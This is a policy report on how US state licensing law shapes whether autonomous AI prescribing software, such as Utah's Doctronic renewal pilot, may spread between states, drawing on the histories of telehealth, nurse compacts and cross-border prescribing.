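# How permission for autonomous AI clinicians may spread between jurisdictions: what telemedicine, nurse licensing and pharmacist prescribing predict

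## Who decides where a clinician may practise?

In the United States, the states rather than the federal government license doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals. A licence from one state generally does not let its holder treat patients in another. A few states have begun to decide whether artificial intelligence (AI) software may diagnose, treat or prescribe without a clinician approving each case. Utah, for example, is piloting software that renews prescriptions. Whether such permission spreads to other states will depend largely on licensing laws written for humans.

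States have already had to adapt that law to three large changes, when doctors began treating patients in other states by video, nurses began working across borders on one licence, and pharmacists began prescribing drugs that once only doctors could. These histories can show what made a permission spread from one state to the next, roughly how long it took, and which powers the states would not give up. They are less useful for predicting how states will treat a practitioner that never sat an examination, because all three changes involved trained people who already held a licence.

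### Practice acts, boards and scope

A practice act is the state law that defines a profession, such as medicine or nursing, and forbids anyone without a licence from practising it. A licensing board is the state body that grants licences, writes the profession's detailed rules and disciplines its members.

Texas is a typical case. The *License to Practice Medicine* chapter of the Texas Occupations Code bars anyone from practising medicine in the state without a licence. To get one, a doctor must have graduated from an approved medical school, completed at least a year of postgraduate training in the United States or Canada, and passed a recognised medical examination and another on Texas medical law. Applicants must also submit fingerprints for a criminal record check, and the state medical board may not license anyone whose licence another state has suspended for cause. These requirements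 take time to process, and legislators gave the board until August 2008 to bring its average processing time within 51 days.

The Texas Medical Board's *Board Rules* page lists the practice acts separately from the board's own rules. The difference matters for anything new, because a board can rewrite its rules but needs the legislature to change the practice act.

Scope of practice is the list of acts that a licence allows its holder to perform. A registered nurse, for example, may give an injection but generally may not perform surgery. The list varies by state, so clinicians with the same qualification can be allowed to do more in one state than in another.

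States had long licensed professions before a challenge reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). In 1882 West Virginia had limited medical practice to graduates of a "reputable" medical college, people who had practised in the state for the ten years before March 1881, and people who passed an examination by the state Board of Health. Dent had practised in Newburg only since 1876, and the board rejected his diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati because it did not consider the college reputable. He kept treating patients, and a jury convicted him. The judge fined him fifty dollars.

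Dent argued that an established practice is property, and that the state had taken his without due process of law. Justice Field, writing for the Court in 1889, accepted that people have a right to follow any lawful calling. But he held that a state may set conditions on it to protect the public from ignorance and fraud, so long as the conditions suit the profession and a person can meet them by reasonable study. Field thought medicine needed such conditions more than most callings, because anyone may have to consult a doctor but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill", so patients have to rely on the licence. He also expected the conditions to change as "new modes of treating disease are discovered".

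In 1903, in *Reetz v. Michigan*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the states' power to set medical qualifications "not open to question". *Dent*, a dispute between one practitioner and one state, established what a state may do. Neither case settled how far Congress could go if it chose to legislate.

### The patient's location decides

Suppose a doctor licensed in Ohio sits in an Ohio office and sees a patient in Texas by video. Which state's permission does the doctor need?

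An Ohio doctor who treats a patient in Texas remotely needs a Texas licence or some other form of Texas approval. Under the *Application to Telemedicine* section of the Texas Occupations Code, a person in another jurisdiction is practising medicine in Texas if they perform, through any medium, an act that is part of care begun in Texas and would affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. There are a few exceptions. A specialist elsewhere may give occasional advice to a Texas doctor in the same specialty who asks for it, and a doctor in a bordering state may order home care or hospice for a Texas resident. Neither covers an Ohio doctor who is treating the patient directly.

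Under the patient-location rule, care takes place where the patient is, so the patient's state decides who may give it. This is the general rule across the country, according to the Center for Connected Health Policy's *Professional Requirements*, a running guide to state telehealth law. The Texas Medical Association's *Accelerating Access* describes a Houston physician whose patients travel from other states for highly specialised treatment. A doctor who wants to follow up with such a patient by video, once the patient is home, must get a licence in the patient's home state, even though the doctor, the patient and the illness are the same as they were in Houston.

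An interstate compact is a contract between states, which each legislature enacts in the same words. Compacts for clinicians are meant to ease practice across state borders, but they include the rule that a clinician practises where the patient is. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1616*, which brought Texas into the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact for doctors, affirms in its opening section that "the practice of medicine occurs where the patient is located", and then puts the doctor under the authority of the medical board there. Article III of the *Nurse Licensure Compact* (2015) binds a nurse to the practice laws of the state where the client is at the time of the service, and subjects the nurse to that state's board and courts. The Florida Senate's *SB 1312* (2026), a bill for a podiatrists' compact, copies the doctors' sentence almost word for word.

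Scope of practice also depends on where the patient is. When nurses work in a second state under the compact, they can do only what that state lets its own nurses do.

### Six ways across a border

A professional who wants to treat patients in another state has six main routes. They differ mostly in who does the checking.

| Route | Who checks the applicant | Who can discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Full second licence | The patient's state, from the beginning | The patient's state |
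| Expedited licence | The doctor's main state of licence; the patient's state then issues its own licence | Every state that issued a licence; a suspension in one spreads to the others |
| Multistate privilege | The home state, against requirements common to all members | The patient's state can withdraw the privilege there; only the home state can act on the licence itself |
| Recognition | Another state; the patient's state accepts the result | The patient's state, on terms that vary |
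| Registration for telehealth only | The home state; the patient's state confirms that the licence is active and clean | The patient's state, over the registration |
| Temporary waiver | The home state alone | The home state over the licence; the patient's state on the waiver's terms |

In every row the home state also keeps its power over the licence it issued.

The doctors' compact offers the expedited licence. A doctor applies to the board in their main member state, usually the one where they live or do much of their work. That board verifies the doctor's education and examinations, runs the criminal record check and issues a letter of qualification. Other member states must then issue their own full licences without rechecking the same documents. If the main state revokes or suspends its licence, all the others automatically take the same status. If any other member board revokes or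 suspends one, the rest are automatically suspended for 90 days while their boards investigate, though a board may end its own suspension early.

Under a multistate privilege, a nurse whose home state has issued a multistate licence may practise in every member state straight away, without a second licence. The arrangement requires a common entry standard, which includes an approved nursing programme, the national examination, a fingerprint check and no felony convictions.

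Recognition is looser. ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the federal health department, describes reciprocity agreements as arrangements, often between neighbours, in which at least one state recognises a licence from the other. That definition includes one-way recognition, but the word "reciprocity" suggests a two-way arrangement, and this report uses it in that sense from here on. The District of Columbia, Maryland and Virginia have recently set up reciprocal licensing for one another's doctors.

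Florida's telehealth registration, which dates from 2019, lets clinicians from other states treat Florida patients remotely while the state keeps authority over them. According to FL HealthSource's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants need an active, unencumbered licence from another state, must have no investigation pending, and must keep to the scope of practice that Florida sets. Registered clinicians may not open an office or see patients in person in Florida, and the state's boards may reprimand them or revoke the registration, according to a Florida Senate analysis of the 2019 bill. Patients can sue in their own county. Eighteen states had a telehealth registration or licence of some sort by autumn 2025, according to the Center for Connected Health Policy (2025).

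Temporary waivers are the fastest way to grant permission to practise and the least durable. The legal-news site Mondaq reported that nearly every state issued them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of those waivers have since lapsed.

States also grant small exceptions that need no application. Thirty-eight states had at least one in 2025, but some are narrow. The Center for Connected Health Policy's *The Cross-State Licensure Continuum* (2024) found only one exception each in Hawaii, Iowa and New Jersey, for clinicians who advise other clinicians. Alabama's covers care given on fewer than ten days a year or to fewer than ten patients a year. Such exceptions are as old as modern licensing. The law used against Dent exempted a doctor "called from another State to treat a particular case".

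From the top of the table to the bottom, responsibility for checking clinicians moves from the patient's state to another state. Authority over discipline moves much less, and authority over scope of practice hardly moves at all. States have been fairly willing to trust one another's paperwork, but much less willing to give up authority over what happens to their residents.

All six routes also apply only to people who already have a licence somewhere. The doctors' compact covers "any person who" graduated from an accredited medical school, and the nurses' compact requires a Social Security number, so software could not qualify under either as written.

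### Device or practice

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the largest federal role here. It decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold, but it does not regulate the practice of medicine. For example, the FDA might clear a surgical robot, but state law determines who may operate with it.

Software that treats patients falls on both sides of that line. It is a product that a company can sell in identical form in fifty states, and it does work that state practice acts reserve for licensed people. Suppose the FDA cleared a program to renew blood-pressure prescriptions. Clearance would mean that the agency was satisfied with the product for that use, but it would not give the program a Texas medical licence or settle whether the company behind it was practising medicine without one. A state's permission would not exempt the company from the FDA's device rules either. The company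 needs permission from both the FDA and the state, unless Congress overrides the states.

The FDA has been moving toward regulating autonomous AI, according to *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 still described AI devices as ones that "rely on the human to interpret the AI outputs". Its January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions put autonomous agents under FDA regulation. The agency had cleared no autonomous prescribing service when the paper was written.

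State boards are no further along. In undated slides for its medical board's AI work group, the State of Utah identifies one gap as the lack of a regulatory category for systems that behave like supervised or semi-autonomous practitioners. The slides also list defining autonomous AI, as distinct from assistive AI, as unfinished work.

For most purposes, AI use can be divided into three levels. AI advises when it gives information or a recommendation and a clinician makes the decision, as with a warning that two drugs interact. It acts under supervision when it initiates a treatment itself, but a clinician reviews the case first and can stop it. Only the third level is autonomous practice, in which AI acts without a clinician reviewing the individual case beforehand, even if one audits a sample of cases later.

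Supervised use is easily mislabelled as autonomous. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of what they call autonomous prescribing, in which an algorithm read laboratory results and prescribed an immune-suppressing drug for graft-versus-host disease, a complication of transplants. A physician could veto each prescription, so by the definitions above the trial tested supervised use. A state that cited it as evidence for letting software act alone would be overstating what it showed.

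One system can also work at two levels. LaRocco and colleagues want prescribing software to act only when its confidence is high, and to pass every other case to a clinician. They concede that this "collapses much of what 'autonomy' conventionally means". But the software still acts alone in the cases it doesn't pass on, and a state has to rule on those cases.

In a survey of 136 American clinicians who prescribe, at most 5% supported letting AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off, whatever the risk of the drug. Support reached 23.5% for refills of low-risk drugs to patients without complex conditions. The respondents were recruited through email lists at several institutions, so these are not national figures, but the gap between these refills and new prescriptions is wide enough to take seriously. Doctors sit on state medical boards, so a proposal to let software handle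 routine refills is likely to meet much less resistance there than one to let it start new treatments.

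## What have states allowed and banned for autonomous AI?

No state licenses software as a clinician. Utah has come closest, by agreeing not to enforce parts of its licensing law against a few companies that use AI to treat patients. One of them, Doctronic, has a contract that would eventually let its software renew prescriptions without a doctor checking each one first. In autumn 2026, doctors in the pilot were still authorising every renewal.

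Elsewhere, legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced bills to license AI medical services, but both failed. Illinois, Nevada and Maine have restricted AI in therapy. Most other states have no law that lets software practise alone, so their practice acts make it illegal by default.

### How Utah waives its own rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI. Each waiver is a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract between the company, the office and the agency that normally regulates the activity. For health care, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's practice acts.

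Any company can apply to Utah for regulatory relief if it uses AI, has or wants customers in the state, and would benefit from the relief. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* has eight steps, beginning with an informal conversation and a proposal of two to ten pages. If that goes well, the company writes a much longer proposal on what the product would do, how the company would introduce it and what could go wrong. The office's staff read it first, followed by outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. The office then tests the product for failures and reads the company's terms of service, privacy policy and insurance. The two sides agree on the terms of the relief only after that.

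The relief varies by company. The state may exempt a company from a rule, cap the fines for breaking it, or allow time (30 days, for example) to fix a violation before any penalty. In return, the company sends the office data every month and publishes a report every quarter. Each report should show how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with one another.

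All parties signed the Doctronic contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. Under the contract, the division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed conduct when its software renews a Utah resident's prescription according to the agreed plan. The same protection covers doctors whose only part in a renewal is being named as the prescriber. The contract also exempts the software from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

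All other laws still apply, and patients can still sue. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Legally, Doctronic has only one Utah agency's promise not to enforce certain rules. The promise lasted 12 months from signing, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The pilot was still running in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended it. On those terms it must end by October 2027. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has given a medical licence to a non-human, even if nobody calls it one, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). That may be a fair description of the pilot's effect.

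### Renewing a prescription for $4

Doctronic already ran a free chatbot that answers health questions and a network of doctors who see patients by video. For a renewal, the patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also request a doctor's review. The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI in medicine.

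The software can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma, high cholesterol and depression. It cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The company left out controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a policy memo of 6 May (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

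That last exclusion is looser than it sounds. Levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, are both on the list, and Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests to be used safely. The office's own memo recommended removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it recommended that the software ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and that patients see a doctor at around day 90. The State of Utah later reported, in slides for the medical board, that one drug had come off the list.

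Critics also object that the software may not see enough of the patient's history. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not kidney function or the doctor's notes from the last visit. The office considered requiring access to the patient's health record for every renewal but decided against it, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and would have found the service harder to use. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and document why any of them refuse.

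The office argued that ordinary care often works with no more information than this. Pharmacists in most states can already give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review. But the office also conceded in the memo that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

The contract divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month. The first phase is supervised use, but the other two would be autonomous practice because a patient could collect the drug before any doctor looked at the case.

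Phase one has lasted far longer than one would expect from a threshold of 250 patients. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients are counted separately for each group of medicines, and state officials have said that they will not begin phase two until the results show consistent safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. "Right now it's still humans in the loop", Matt Pavelle, a co-founder, told the publication. This was still the case in the autumn.

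Headlines often gave a different impression. On 6 July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor". ABC News reported the same day that doctors were reviewing every order in the same pilot. Constantin's phrase described what the contract would allow later.

### What the first results show

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. News reports have quoted two figures from it for how often doctors agreed with the software, 91% and 97%, which measure different things.

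Suppose 100 patients ask for a renewal. At the rates in the data sheet, the software would recommend renewing about 72 and pass the other 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the 72 would agree in about 66 cases (91%) and ask for more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other six or seven. A second doctor would review those and approve most of them, bringing the total approved to about 70 of the 72 (97%).

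The 91% is the better measure of agreement. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had declined to approve, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Second doctors might have objected to some of the 66 approvals if they had reviewed those too.

The doctors also thought that the software had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on, or about nine of the 28. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy commented in the data sheet that "for a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate," according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it does, the results so far will be a weaker guide to how the software behaves.

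The sample was also small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They judged each renewal on information the software had collected, so their agreement with it shows little about whether it missed something. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another. That is a fairer test than perfect agreement, but it has the same limitation.

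The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, reported no serious incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team found that someone deliberately trying to trick the system might succeed, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had postponed measuring most outcomes until later phases.

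Journalists later obtained figures for January to September, which Nonalgorithmic has summarised. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made. Doctors were still authorising everything, so "completed" cannot mean that the software issued the drug alone. The share is far below the 72% in May, perhaps because the larger total includes people who gave up, failed an identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list.

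Among the renewals that doctors reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. In phase one, doctors can stop such renewals before the pharmacy fills them. In phase three, they would check 5–10% of cases afterwards, so they could expect to see about one of the 13. The safety of phase three therefore depends mostly on how rare and how serious these errors are, and much less on the overall rate of agreement. Ten volunteer clinicians have started reviewing the company's data for the state, and they should be able to judge this better than the company's own doctors can.

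### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also wrote that each renewal requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects and new drug interactions, so it is not a routine administrative task. They warned that patients who keep refilling without such a review may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

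The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested that it had bypassed the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting. But they invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The two sides have since formed a working group.

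The Utah dispute suggests that medical boards may resist autonomous AI even for refills. In the survey of prescribers by LaRocco and colleagues, refills of low-risk drugs drew more support than any new prescription, yet most of Utah's board opposed even those. The pilot went ahead because the legislature had given another office the power to waive the rules. A company could expect much more difficulty getting approval in a state where the medical board has to consent.

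Outside groups have mostly objected to what comes after phase one. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned the office in May that doctors review only an initial set of cases in such pilots, and that human review then becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board in June to press for safeguards that would keep physicians in charge. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has raised the related risk of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after a state has accepted it, and the new version gets less scrutiny than the first.

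Doctronic's founders have responded that they are being cautious. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the first drug list was "very conservative" and that the company had deliberately left out injectables, though it hopes to add some once the system has proved safe. The founders regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission.

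Who would pay for a mistake is also disputed. The office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice, denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Its May memo proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Nonalgorithmic reports that researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* at the end of August still described terms that capped damages and required arbitration. Doctronic says it has AI malpractice insurance. But Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

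### More pilots, and the first new prescriptions

Utah has kept adding pilots despite the dispute. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists programmes run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The pilots the state announced in October cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, and have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals, which the state has asked the board to help evaluate.

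Nolla's acne pilot is the biggest departure because its software can issue a patient's first prescription as well as renewals. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes it as the first state-regulated path of its kind. Acne is a cautious place to start, since a doctor can judge much of the condition from a photograph. Doctors must review every case, and no company has yet reached the stage where its software can act without a doctor.

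### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026 the office, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, posted draft legislation titled "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" for the 2027 session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft in detail.

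The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what the software does before a clinician decides:

- **Assistive** software drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider has decided to act.
- **Directive** software carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol.
- **Integrated autonomous** software diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review".

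Meaningful review means that a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it. Under the draft, five practices do not count:

- checking only a sample of outputs
- checking an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software worked, or that someone filled in the form, without judging the output itself
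- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- giving the reviewer too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one

This definition would settle most arguments about whether a doctor is "in the loop". Doctronic's phase one could count as meaningful review if its doctors have enough time and information. Phases two and three would not, because doctors would check decisions only afterwards or check only a sample. The definition also bars outputs from going ahead by default, which is stricter than many companies would like. If a doctor had an hour to veto a prescription and let the hour pass, that would not count as review.

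Under the draft, directive and integrated autonomous software could operate in Utah only inside the sandbox, under a regulatory mitigation agreement, with no permanent licence available. These agreements are temporary. When one expired, the company would have to go back to having a doctor approve every decision, or persuade the legislature to open another route.

Liability depends on whether a clinician reviews the AI's output. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught it. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

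If software acts before any review, the draft treats whoever controls it as a health care provider who can be sued for malpractice, as a doctor can. The controllers are the developer and anyone else with the authority or practical ability to deploy, configure or disable the system. An injured patient could recover full damages from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic notes that the text does not rule out treating a hospital as a controller if it configures the software. Regulatory mitigation agreements could not waive malpractice liability, so the terms that the office objected to in Doctronic's case would be much harder to defend.

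If the legislature passes something like this, Utah will have stricter definitions than most states, along with the most active programme of pilots. Other states could copy the definitions without the pilots.

### The licensing bills in Idaho and Iowa

Utah waives its licensing law for a company. Two 2026 bills, Idaho's HB 945 and Iowa's HSB 766, would have changed the law to create a licence for AI medical services, but neither passed.

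Both bills drew on a model act from the Cicero Institute, a policy group based in Texas. The act would have states license the company that runs an AI as a type of health care provider, alongside doctors and nurses. The company would then hold a licence that the state could suspend, which Doctronic does not have. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has a related draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, that would create a provider type called the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". ALEC posts drafts like this one before its members have voted on them.

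The August version of the Cicero Institute's model *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) came with the argument that telemedicine, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all advanced through supervised practice, and that AI should follow "that same proven governance model". The comparison holds for the supervised stage but is weaker for the licence, because nurse practitioners had already trained and passed examinations as nurses before states widened their scope of practice. The model act also includes a performance benchmark for the AI and clauses on whether one state should recognise another's approval.

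New scope-of-practice bills often fail several times before they pass, so two failures in one year do not mean that licensing bills will keep failing. But the failures suggest that a temporary waiver is easier to get than a licence, because a waiver needs an agreement with officials who already have the power to grant it, while a licence needs a majority in both chambers of a legislature.

Several other states could follow Utah's route. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, ABC News reports, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) covers sandboxes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona. Each of these states would still have to decide whether to waive its practice act for software.

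### Where states have said no

Most state restrictions on clinical AI apply to mental health care. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Illinois therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A 2025 Nevada law prohibits companies from offering AI programmed to provide mental health care that requires a licence, with fines of up to $15,000. Maine has since restricted AI in therapy too.

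Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach. One of its earlier regulatory mitigation agreements was with ElizaChat, whose app schools can offer to teenagers for their mental health, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. An app like that could lead to fines in Illinois or Nevada if it provided therapy.

A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review a claim personally before an insurer denies it as medically unnecessary, so an insurer cannot leave the denial to an algorithm. The law does not address software that treats patients, and Arizona also runs a sandbox that might admit such software.

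Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), lawyers who surveyed state legislation in May, found that states across the country were limiting autonomous clinical decisions, requiring providers to tell patients when they use AI, and restricting AI in behavioural health. Utah and a few others had also opened sandboxes. The two approaches are compatible because both assume that a licensed human should make the decision, and a sandbox permits a limited exception that the state can withdraw.

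State legislatures are paying much more attention to AI and health than they did a few years ago. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff counted 247 bills on the subject in at least 41 states from 2023 to 2025, 168 of them introduced in 2025. Most of these dealt with how clinicians and others use AI in health care. The count shows wide interest in regulating AI, but it is little evidence of support for letting AI practise alone.

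The table groups states by their position in December 2026. Arizona appears twice.

| Stance | States | Position of software that acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs clinical AI pilots in a sandbox | Utah | Possible under an agreement, but doctors still authorise every Doctronic renewal |
| Has a sandbox, with no licence for AI clinicians | Arizona, Delaware, Texas, Wyoming | Illegal unless the state waives its practice act for a company |
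| Rejected or dropped a bill to license AI services | Idaho, Iowa | Illegal under the practice act |
| Restricts AI in therapy | Illinois, Maine, Nevada | Specific limits on therapy; the practice act covers other care |
| Restricts AI in insurers' decisions | Arizona | A doctor must review denials; the law does not cover treatment |
| No specific route for autonomous practice | Most other states | Illegal under the practice act |

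## How did telehealth come to cross state lines?

States have kept the rule that a doctor needs permission from the patient's state. Over the past 30 years they have made that permission easier to get, and for a year or two during the COVID-19 pandemic most of them stopped requiring it. The pandemic waivers are the closest precedent for Utah's AI pilots, because in both cases states set licensing rules aside for a limited time without changing the practice act.

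### A special licence that few states adopted

By the mid-1990s, doctors could read scans and advise patients in other states electronically. The Federation of State Medical Boards, the association of the boards that license doctors, had a committee working on how to license people who already held a licence elsewhere. In 1995 the committee raised telemedicine as a problem that boards needed to address, according to the federation's later *Report of the Special Committee on License Portability*. The federation followed in 1996 with a model act, a draft law for legislatures to copy.

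Under the model act, a doctor with a full licence in one state could get a special licence to treat patients in another state, but only remotely. The doctor would accept the authority of the board in the patient's state. Doctors who treated only a few patients in other states each year would need no extra licence.

Only about ten states ever created a licence of this kind, and their terms differed. A doctor with patients in twenty states still needed a full licence in most of them. Few states adopted the model act, probably in part because it helped doctors elsewhere, while a state's own doctors gained nothing unless other states did the same.

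### Prosecuting doctors who prescribed online

Online pharmacies spread faster than special licences. A customer filled in a questionnaire, a doctor somewhere approved it, and a pharmacy posted the drug. In 2003 California fined out-of-state doctors $48 million for almost 2,000 of these prescriptions, which were for drugs such as Viagra. That was probably the largest set of penalties a medical board had ever levied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Chasing Web Medics Who Prescribe Sight Unseen*. But a lawyer for two of the doctors argued that California had no jurisdiction over them, and it was far from clear that the state would ever collect.

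A doctor who prescribed across state lines could face criminal charges. In 2005 Christian Hageseth, a doctor in Fort Collins, Colorado, prescribed an antidepressant to a California student he had never met, based on an online questionnaire. The student later killed himself. The San Mateo County district attorney charged Hageseth with one felony count of practising medicine without a California licence, according to American Medical News (2007).

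Hageseth argued that California could not prosecute him for something he did in Colorado. In *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Court of Appeal accepted that he was not in California during the alleged offence and had no agent there. But it let the prosecution go ahead because a state can punish conduct elsewhere that a person intends to take effect within its borders. Hageseth pleaded no contest in 2009 and was sentenced to nine months in jail.

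The *Hageseth* ruling backed the patient-location rule with criminal law. Congress added federal limits on prescribing controlled drugs online in 2008, and some states have since passed shield laws to protect their clinicians from prosecution elsewhere over abortion. The ruling suggests that an AI company would have a poor defence if it kept its staff and servers out of a state but its software prescribed to people who live there.

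### Texas and the first visit

Some states also required doctors to examine patients in person before prescribing, which ruled out telehealth for most new patients even when the doctor had the right licence. The biggest fight over this rule was in Texas, between the medical board and Teladoc, a company that connects patients with doctors by phone or video. Teladoc used doctors with Texas licences, so the dispute was about how they could practise, but the outcome determined whether a national company could offer Texans the service it sold elsewhere.

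In January 2015 the board issued an emergency rule requiring a face-to-face visit before a prescription. Teladoc persuaded a state court to block it temporarily, so the board adopted a permanent version through its normal procedure on 10 April, according to the federal court order in *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (W.D. Tex. 2015). The new rule required the doctor and patient to be in the same place for a physical examination (Jones Day, *Antitrust Immunity for State Agencies Continues to Narrow*, 2015). Teladoc sued in federal court on 29 April, arguing that the doctors on the board were competitors who had agreed to keep out a cheaper rival, in breach of antitrust law.

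This argument would have been much less likely to succeed a few months earlier. Federal antitrust law generally does not apply to a state's own regulation, and boards had relied on that immunity. In February 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed it in a case about North Carolina's dental board. Practising dentists controlled the board, which had told non-dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. The Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it.

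Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas rule while the case went on. On 14 December 2015 he refused to dismiss the antitrust claim because the board had not shown that anyone in state government was supervising the rule, according to Troutman's *Texas Medical Board Loses Bid for State Action Immunity*. The board appealed and warned in a June 2016 brief that the case could seriously impair the work of state agencies, according to Mintz's *Texas Medical Board Seeks State Action Immunity Protection in Fifth Circuit Brief* (2016). It dropped the appeal that autumn, so the appeals court never ruled on whether the board was immune from the claim.

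The legislature ended the dispute in 2017 with a law that let doctors take on new patients by video, or by phone if they also reviewed relevant images or medical records. The law barred the board from holding telehealth to a higher standard than in-person care. Teladoc then dropped its suit.

An AI company could bring an antitrust suit like Teladoc's against a board made up largely of doctors if the board wrote a rule against something the practice act allows. Such a suit wouldn't work against the practice act itself, because a legislature's own laws are immune from federal antitrust law. In most states the practice act stops software from treating patients alone, so a company would usually have to persuade the legislature to change it.

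### An expedited licence for doctors

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact succeeded where the model act had failed. Wyoming's medical board suggested that boards explore a compact, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Ready for Consideration by States*, and the Federation of State Medical Boards drafted one. The Medical Board of California's *Federation of State Medical Boards Summary* (2014) records the drafters' promise that joining would be voluntary and that boards would keep their powers to license and discipline doctors.

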